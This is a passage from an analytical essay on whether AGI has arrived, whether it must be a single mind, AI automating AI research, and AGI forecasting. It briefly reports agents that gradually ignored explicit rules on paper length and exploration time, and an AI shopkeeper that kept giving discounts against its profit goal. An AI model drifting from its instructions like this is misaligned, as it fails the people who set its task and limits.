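The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. These models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of their values were ones a developer wouldn't want. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others. But the models only had to choose between two imaginary outcomes, and choosing consistently doesn't show that a model would spend a week working towards the outcome it chose.

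*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) looked at what models do when they fail. It divided error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 8 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 1. Only the first model behaves as if it had a consistent goal, although the goal is wrong.

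Models' incoherence, the share of their error that comes from variance, grew as they spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent, or even less so. Because incoherence is a proportion, it can rise while total error falls. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and its variance stays at 1, its incoherence rises from 10% to 50% although its total error falls from 10 to 2.

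The two papers are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still stray from its task over hundreds of steps. Kirgis and colleagues saw something like this when their agents gradually stopped following explicit rules about the paper's length and how long to spend exploring. Anthropic did too, when an AI shopkeeper that was supposed to make a profit kept giving discounts.

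### Has AGI arrived?

Some people think AI already has human-level intelligence despite these failures. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued this in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They say general intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth but not a humanlike way of thinking, and that it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They also reply to the objection that language models lack goals of their own, arguing that an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent.

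This is a good argument against demanding more of machines than of people. But if an intelligence can be general without acting on its own, as the reply about the oracle holds, then showing that AI has general intelligence doesn't show that it works as a complete agent.

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. He later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond their statements.

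The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that the claim came with "no evidence and no definitions". He preferred ten tasks that he had earlier proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and Astra's results suggest that it comes close. Others include writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Forrester objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and it has a point, since hardly any human could do eight of the ten. Marcus had also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which sets a much lower standard, that of a well-educated adult.

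The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community Goertzel helped found, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) stresses that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that neither Brockman nor Huang said which definition or evidence he had in mind.

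The results the society collected are very uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. Some tests require a body, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. ARC Prize, which produced the most striking of Astra's results, calls them meaningful progress towards generalisation but says explicitly that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

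The society also noticed that the evidence for AGI could come from more than one system. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A stronger, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The society warns against counting this solution among Astra's achievements, because a single system may not have all the abilities that several systems have between them.

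## Must artificial general intelligence be a single mind?

If several AI systems could together do nearly everything a person can, their users might not care that no single system could do it all. The complaint that AI research produces only fragments assumes that AI can't match people until the parts are joined in one humanlike agent. This assumption is appealing largely because people experience their own minds as one thing that sees, remembers and decides.

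### Is the human mind one thing?

Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, thought this experience was misleading. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. When a child builds a tower of blocks, a process called Builder calls on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put, and each of these calls on simpler ones. Builder can't see or grasp anything, and Find works without any concept of a tower. Other processes push the child to eat, sleep or knock the tower over, and the processes compete to control what the child does.

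In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that only part of the mind is divided into modules. He thought perception and language depend on modules, which work fast and automatically and can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. But deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows. A manager who wonders whether an employee is really ill may think about the symptoms of flu, the employee's voice on the phone and the date of a football match. A module confined to one subject couldn't do this, and Fodor doubted that anyone would soon explain how people do it.

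Patients with a "split brain" show that a person can feel unified without being unified. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. In an experiment from the 1970s, one patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. His right hand then chose a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow. When asked about the shovel, he said without hesitation that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

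Critics of Minsky and Fodor usually cite the general factor in people's test scores, which suggests a single underlying ability. But if Thomson was right that many small overlapping processes could produce this factor, it is compatible with both a unified mind and one made of many parts.

People have one body and, in normal health, memories that most of their faculties can use. However many processes a mind contains, together they have to produce one decision about where to walk next. So the human example gives little reason to think a general intelligence must be a single mechanism, but better reason to think its parts need shared information and some way to reach a decision.

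### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI can become fully general without any system that resembles a mind. His unit is the service, such as translating a document or designing a part for an aircraft. The argument has four steps:

- Advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
- The tasks in AI research and development are human tasks, so AI will gradually automate those too.
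- The result will include a service that develops new services.
- A collection of services that can develop whatever else its users need is generally capable, even if none of its members is.

The last step depends on separating learning from doing. A person uses the same brain to learn to drive and to drive, but a company can collect data from a fleet of cars, millions of miles a day, train a new driving program centrally and send it to every car. The program in each car doesn't need to be able to learn. Likewise, a translation service might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but there would be no reason for it to use that knowledge for anything else.

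In Drexler's model, some services coordinate others, and people still decide what they want done. The services are therefore more integrated than the apps on a phone.

Drexler's argument is weakest at its first step, the hypothesis that AI can automate every human task. If that is true, AI will be general in some form, and his argument shows that the form need not be a single agent. But the argument can't show that the hypothesis is true. Someone could accept all his reasoning and still think that a collection of narrow systems will never be able to do some tasks, such as choosing a research question.

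Drexler wrote his report between 2016 and 2018, before large language models became the main product of AI companies. At the time, it was natural to imagine a separately trained system for each task. Today the same network can translate, write code and draft contracts when given different instructions and tools. This is consistent with his view that users should care about the service and not about what provides it, but there is now much less reason to expect the systems providing it to be narrow.

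### A patchwork of agents

In a newer proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of cooperating agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. Their reasons are mostly economic. Agents have different strengths because developers give them different tools and software. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, make it easier for agents to use tools and to find and employ one another. As the cost of connecting agents falls, more connections form and the network can do more.

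They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. Another searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and another writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into an analysis that none of the agents could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned with safety. Developers usually test one model at a time, so nobody may notice when a network of agents becomes generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They would also accept a patchwork of agents that hires people for narrow or physical jobs as a weaker form of AGI, provided the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

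The example of the financial report has become less convincing, because a single language model with a search tool and a place to run code can now do every step. The four agents in the example might well be copies of one model. The paper also describes most models as unable to handle software tasks that take people three hours, whereas METR's latest estimate for a leading model was at least 16 hours. As single agents improve, fewer tasks require a patchwork of them.

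Cost is a better argument for separate specialists, since a business has no reason to pay for a highly capable general system to read invoices. However, a collection of cheap specialists is not AGI if they all lack the same ability. For example, a thousand agents without lasting memory would still need a shared record and something to decide what goes into it.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

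Drexler describes other ways to reach general ability, as do Tomašev and colleagues, but LeCun and three co-authors reject the goal itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* starts from the claim that people aren't general either. It argues that evolution made them good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and that they call themselves general because they can't see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so on this view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

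The next premise is that resources are limited, so a system that devotes them all to one task should do better at it than a system that divides them among many. The paper supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. It adds that training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each, if the tasks compete for the same parameters. AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein shapes because its designers concentrated on proteins. LeCun and his co-authors therefore want AI that can quickly learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new skill.

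In December 2025, Demis Hassabis publicly wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would perform well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis argued that brains are extremely general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything computable. The paper argues in reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

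A person could be able to learn an enormous range of things with unlimited resources and still learn only a sliver of all possible things in a human lifetime. Neither point determines whether AI can match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, because AI would need only the range of abilities that people actually have.

The theorem is also weaker support than it seems, because it concerns an average over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. The argument about competing tasks is stronger, and engineers have partly accepted it by building networks that send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. But such a network is still one system, and the paper allows that a combined system could keep up with the specialists if it specialised internally. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts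 as one system.

LeCun and his co-authors propose aiming for a system that could quickly learn to beat people at anything they do. Such a system would be broader than most definitions of AGI require.

### The case for integration

The main practical argument for one integrated system is that information gets lost when work passes from one part to another. Suppose a footnote in a company's filing says that half the year's revenue came from selling a building. If the agent that extracts the figures passes on only the revenue, the agent that analyses trends will report strong growth, because it has no information about the sale. The expert systems in the Pilot's Associate gave conflicting advice for a similar reason, until their engineers added a shared graph of plans.

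LeCun has used a simple formula to argue that language models are unreliable over long outputs, and it applies at least as well to a chain of specialists. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, and nothing corrects the errors, then

chance that the whole result is right = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each handover has a 5% chance of losing something essential, a chain of ten handovers succeeds about 60% of the time. This assumes that nothing corrects the errors, but a language model can notice its own mistake and go back, and a good coordinator can check each specialist's work. However, a coordinator can recognise a missing footnote only if it understands accounting, so it can't be a simple router.

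Some problems also need knowledge from several fields at once. Suppose children in a town start falling ill. A doctor could find lead in their blood, an engineer might know that the town recently changed its water supply, and a chemist would know that the new water corrodes old pipes. None of these facts alone is enough to trace the illness to the pipes, and a system that assigned each question to one specialist would probably send this one to medicine. This is a practical example of Fodor's point about belief, since nobody can say in advance which knowledge will matter.

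Kurshan (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, warns that connecting separately developed abilities may require redesigning them completely. But she argues against looking for one universal design, and expects AGI systems with different uses to have different structures. An integrated system can therefore have many parts, as long as somebody designs them to work together.

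A tool AI gives people information and waits for them to act, while an agent AI acts for itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would win in the market because waiting for people is slow. He also thought agents would become better at thinking, because they can also choose what to read, which experiment to run, how long to work on a problem and which tool to use. A system that makes these choices well will learn more from the same resources than one that can't make them.

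The history of programming with AI fits his prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Drexler expected competition to give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That may still be true of boards and governments, but programmers have quickly handed over many smaller decisions.

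Branwen's argument supports a single point of control more than a single mind. An agent that sends protein questions to AlphaFold and arithmetic to a calculator has all the advantages he describes. So the arguments for integration are good reasons to expect a capable coordinator with broad knowledge and access to everything its specialists find, but they don't show that the coordinator must do all the work itself or resemble a person.

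### Can AI build the faculties it lacks?

A collection of specialists might also build whatever abilities it lacks, if AI becomes good enough at programming and research. An engineer who can't fly can design an aeroplane, and an AI system without lasting memory might help to invent one that has it. AI that could do this would essentially be Drexler's service that develops other services, and by 2026 companies had begun to measure their progress towards it.

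Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no person involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal records, including Slack messages, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work it measured had reached AL5.

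The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Claude could lead 90% of the work, and progress might still barely speed up if the remaining 10% limits the overall speed. A single percentage also doesn't show whether Claude is leading work on memory or on routine maintenance.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several more of the companies' figures, and Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of spending on coding agents. Each figure leaves something important open:

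| Measurement | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Whether the extra code improves the models |
| Research decisions by Claude compared with those of human researchers | Claude did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Whether good single decisions add up to a good project |
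| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report | About fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview | Whether people can judge their own speed |
| OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher | Almost nothing in February 2026, about $600 in late August | What the researchers gained from it |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models | 100 times larger after six months | How large the share was to begin with |

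Faster coding can also just move the delay to another stage of a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code took half of a project's time and AI made it eight times faster, the project would still take 56% as long as before, and even instant coding would only cut the total time in half.

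Tests of actual research gains are less encouraging. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup costs about $2,500 of a skilled person's time. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such speedups. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far.

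*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but reaches only the low fruit. The robot may pick these apples very fast and then have little left to do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar limit. They did all the engineering but abandoned promising ideas too early.

### How strong would the feedback have to be?

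People often call the process in which AI improves AI recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any feedback at all and others only for fully automatic progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question: when would AI progress keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the computing power stayed the same? Their simplest estimate multiplies three quantities:

r × u × c > 1

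- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient if a developer needs less computing power to train an equally capable model.
- u is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- c is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. From Epoch's data they estimate c at about 6.5, using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the scale. On that scale, u is roughly the proportional gain in research effort from one more point. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

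To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers any time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. This is below the threshold, so on this estimate AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

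The inputs are too uncertain for this conclusion to carry much weight. The fourfold gain is self-reported, probably too high, and comes from users of a different model, Mythos Preview. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and the authors think the gain per point is rising. The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the 9% gain. If research effort were instead growing ninefold a year, the threshold would be 31%. In a note published by METR (2026) in July, two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

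Even a real acceleration might not produce the missing faculties. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the loop going, so AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper, and at other tasks a computer can check, while its judgement and its ability to learn on the job hardly improve. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

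Work on narrow tasks could still advance general abilities. In their example, a system aimed only at raising benchmark scores discovers a method that lets a model learn from few examples and update its parameters while people are using it. This method would supply much of what GPT-5 lacked when it scored zero for storing memories.

Such a discovery is possible, but the loop is poorly suited to finding it. An agent can find out within minutes whether a change makes training faster, and try another if it doesn't. But it may have to wait until June to find out whether a model has retained what a colleague taught it in January, unless researchers first find a short test that reliably predicts the result.

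## What do advances in separate abilities tell forecasters?

Forecasters can't observe progress toward AGI directly, so they have to decide how much each separate advance, such as a program winning at chess or passing a law exam, should change their estimate of how close AGI is. Critics have argued since the 1960s that such advances often shouldn't change the estimate at all.

### The first-step fallacy

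The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term "first-step fallacy" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, and returned to it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The fallacy is to imagine a single line running from the earliest AI programs to human intelligence, "so that any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Mitchell's examples include two IBM systems that did not grow into general ones. Admirers called Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing.

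In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Dreyfus thought the obstacle that people failed to foresee was always common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s fit his account. Specialists wrote down the rules they believed they followed but left out everyday knowledge they used without noticing, and the programs broke down in unfamiliar situations.

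An advance is evidence that AGI is near only if it is more likely to happen when AGI is near than when it is far. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. Deep Blue played chess by searching millions of moves, and engineers could build such a computer whether AGI was near or far, so it should leave the estimate at 20%. If another advance is twice as likely when AGI is near, the estimate should rise to (0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or 33%. Dreyfus was right about Deep Blue, but his argument doesn't show that every advance should leave the estimate unchanged.

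Mitchell's third example, GPT-3, is much less convincing now than it was in 2021, when she listed the description of it as a "step toward general intelligence" alongside the claims for Deep Blue and Watson. OpenAI then extended the same method, and GPT-3's successors write software, operate computers and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-3 was therefore at least a step towards breadth. Mitchell had allowed for this possibility. She wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough or whether something more fundamental was missing, and they still disagree about this for lasting memory.

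It has become harder to argue that AI lacks common sense. Mitchell said charades was far beyond any AI of the time, because it takes acting, language and an understanding of other people's minds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic researcher's account written after an October meeting on AI safety, says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are confident will stay out of AI's reach for long. That is one person's impression, and AI may lack an ability that nobody has yet described, but critics who say an essential ability is missing ought to be able to name it.

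Two other mistakes on Mitchell's list still matter to forecasters. One is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg said that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to do better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. Ten years later GPT-5, a rival's model and one of the best available, still had large gaps in vision and hearing. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people find perception and movement easy because these abilities evolved over a billion years, whereas deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. Forecasters ignore this difference when they see AI master research mathematics and infer that it will soon do housework.

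Forecasters can also go wrong by trusting a benchmark's name. When programs outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, journalists reported that computers were becoming better readers than humans. But the test covered only a limited kind of reading, and programs could answer some of the questions using statistical shortcuts. A forecaster who concluded then that reading was a solved problem would have been years early.

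### Bundy's zoo of machines

In 2017 Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in Communications of the ACM that AI systems tend to be highly expert in very narrow areas and to have no expertise elsewhere. His examples were Deep Blue, which played chess but couldn't move its own pieces; Watson; a self-driving car that won a DARPA race in 2007 but couldn't play chess; and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Bundy pictured intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which AI was advancing in many directions. If he was right, forecasters could infer little about progress in one direction from progress in another.

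He considered joining such systems with a "Big Switch", in effect a router, but noted that researchers generally thought this inadequate because it would not integrate different mental processes as people do. He expected AI's areas of success to widen gradually and its areas of "dumbness" to shrink without disappearing. But he expected this to produce a variety of machines, each suited to its task, with people coordinating them and stepping in when one met a problem it couldn't handle. He borrowed an analogy from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. People understand how birds fly and could build ever closer imitations of one, but this would be very expensive, and aeroplanes already meet the need.

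Bundy was more pessimistic about AGI itself. In a review dated November 2016 of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an American government report, he called narrow systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that the disappointing progress in AGI would improve in the foreseeable future. Seven months later, researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design that today's language models are built on.

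So Bundy was wrong to expect a zoo of many machines, because one network now does the work he thought would need them, and a business can buy it ready-made. He was right that the areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing, which fairly describes AI's uneven abilities.

In reply to a reader's letter in Communications of the ACM, he said his main point was that people easily extrapolate from spectacular success in a narrow area to success elsewhere. This warning needs revising for language models, because the general factor makes some extrapolation from one academic test to another reasonable, though not to tasks that need something all the models lack.

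### Waiting for the slowest faculty

If AGI needs every faculty, it can't arrive before the last one does. Advances in nine of ten faculties may therefore hardly change the forecast for AGI if the tenth is expected much later.

Suppose AGI requires ten faculties, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by a certain year. If the faculties are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If either all are ready or none is, the chance is 80%. A forecaster can therefore be quite confident about each faculty and still be very unsure about AGI without knowing how strongly the faculties are linked.

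A standard way to model the cases in between is to give every faculty a score with two parts, a shared part Z and a part of its own. Z stands for whatever helps or hinders all ten at once, such as money, computing power or a new training method. Both parts follow the normal distribution, and a faculty is ready if its score is above a threshold chosen to give 80% overall. For a correlation of ρ between the scores,

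chance that one faculty is ready, given Z = Φ((0.84 + √ρ × Z)/√(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ at 0.5, this becomes Φ(1.19 + Z). If shared conditions are average (Z = 0), each faculty has an 88% chance of being ready, and all ten have a 29% chance. If conditions are good (Z = 1), the figures are 99% and 87%. If they are bad (Z = −1), they are 58% and less than 1%. Averaging over all values of Z gives a 38% chance that all ten are ready. A correlation of 0.8 raises it only to 57%, because ten faculties offer many opportunities for one to be late.

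Critics of such calculations usually object that multiplying the probabilities of many stages makes almost anything look unlikely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, put Trump's chances of clearing each at about even, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won. Clearing one hurdle was evidence that he would clear the next, so the later odds should have been higher than the first.

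The same thing happens with faculties. In the model with a correlation of 0.5, once nine are ready, the chance that the tenth is ready too is 95%, up from 80% at the start. The list may also include something AGI doesn't need, or something that a harness can supply well enough. These are good reasons to think 11% is too low. But the list may also omit an eleventh faculty that nobody has thought to test, in which case even a correct calculation gives too high a chance.

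The dispute therefore depends on evidence about the correlation. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for it in more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from the US government's list of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of how well AI did them. Progress was mostly a "rising tide", meaning steady improvement on most tasks, rather than "crashing waves", meaning sudden jumps on a few tasks while the rest did not change. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI to reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just sufficient.

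This is good evidence that abilities rise together within written work. It is much weaker evidence about the abilities most likely to arrive late, because Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could attempt. The study did not cover learning a job over several months or clearing a table. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest less even progress, since reasoning improved greatly between the two models and memory storage did not improve at all.

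Different speeds don't prove a low correlation, though, because the correlation in the model is between surprises, or how early or late each faculty arrives compared with expectations. If everyone expected memory to take ten years longer than mathematics, and both then arrived two years early, the surprises would be strongly correlated despite the ten-year gap. The faculties also share powerful causes. A collapse in funding would delay all of them, and an AI system that could do research well might speed up work on all of them.

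A model in which most abilities advance together and a few lag behind is probably more realistic than one with ten equal, separate abilities. If eight of the ten advance as a group, the other two are independent of the group and of each other, and the group and each of the other two have an 80% chance of being ready, then the chance that all ten are ready is 0.8³, or 51%. News about the two lagging abilities then matters far more than further gains within the group, which forecasters can mostly ignore.

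### Hanson's four centuries

The economist Robin Hanson tried to turn progress in separate fields directly into a date. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his old field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. Over the next five years he put the same question to other experts he met, usually people with about twenty years in their field. Dividing twenty years by the share they reported gives the total time needed:

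| Field and expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies (Melanie Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 380 |
| Representing knowledge (Murray Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | 180 |
| Language (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 80 |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Satisfying constraints (Boi Faltings, 2013) | Already past human level | None |

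Hanson asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. This was a sensible precaution, because people can define a field in hindsight around whatever succeeded.

The research group AI Impacts used the answers to estimate when human-level AI (HLAI) would arrive. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020. Answers to a similar question from 107 machine-learning researchers in 2016 gave a median of only 36 years.

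Experience explains part of the difference. The median was 24 years among the 2016 respondents with less than ten years in their field, and 142 years among the eight with at least twenty. Veterans may have been harder to impress. But if most of the progress was recent, newer researchers would also have seen faster average progress during their time in the field. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their field was accelerating, which a calculation based on a constant pace leaves out.

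AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level. On the slowest-component model, it would arrive only when the last field did, and Dollar's answer alone would put the date after 3900.

The long estimates have held up poorly. At the pace Cardie estimated, language processing would have reached human level in about 2093, yet within ten years language models could do most of the tasks the field had been studying. They could also solve many of the letter puzzles used in research on analogies, such as deciding what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". Grasping has advanced more slowly, but Meta's V-JEPA 2 could put unfamiliar objects in the right place in most attempts only eleven years after Dollar's answer. No one seems to have asked the same experts Hanson's question again, so there are no new percentages to compare with the old ones.

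The experts may have judged past progress correctly. The extrapolation went wrong mainly because one method, training large networks on a great deal of data, later advanced language, vision and analogy together. Hanson's calculation assumes that each field advances at its own rate through its own work, so it doesn't allow for a shared cause.

Hanson has since moved to a different kind of argument. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives a median estimate of roughly 2150 for human-level AI and says he is fairly sure it won't come in the next thirty years. He points out that impressive demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and he would rather look at what people pay for. They spend far more on human labor than on machines, more on machines than on computers, and more on computers than on AI. He would start to worry once AI's share became large.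 Flashy demonstrations don't affect this measure, but it may give very late warning, since buyers pay for a technology only after it works.

### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016, and it asks about human-level AI in two ways. In AI Impacts' definitions, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants get one question and some the other. These are the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance:

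| Year of the answers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues with 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published the newest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report in Portfolio, the survey team invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. The team thinks that staff of the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. The 2042 estimate is therefore nearly two years old, predates GPT-5, and mostly reflects the views of people outside the companies that build the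 largest models.

The gap between the columns makes little sense. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations can't logically be later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to use the machines, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that someone could build them. Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure why the answers are so far apart.

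The wording of the two survey questions may explain the gap between their answers. "Every task" may call to mind a long list of separate items, many of which AI can already do, while "every occupation" may call to mind a nurse or a site manager getting through a whole day. If so, researchers are much more optimistic about AI gaining separate abilities than about it combining them, even when the two questions logically ask for the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the two sets of answers into one estimate. This makes the survey easier to quote, but the middle of two inconsistent answers isn't necessarily more accurate than either.

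*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurate forecasts are. The institute's panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so the system doesn't have to do plumbing but must meet a very high standard in law and research.

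Both dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median estimate of that chance was 80%, so an expert with typical views on both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. AI Impacts' dates have no such condition, so comparing the two surveys directly makes the panel look more optimistic than it is.

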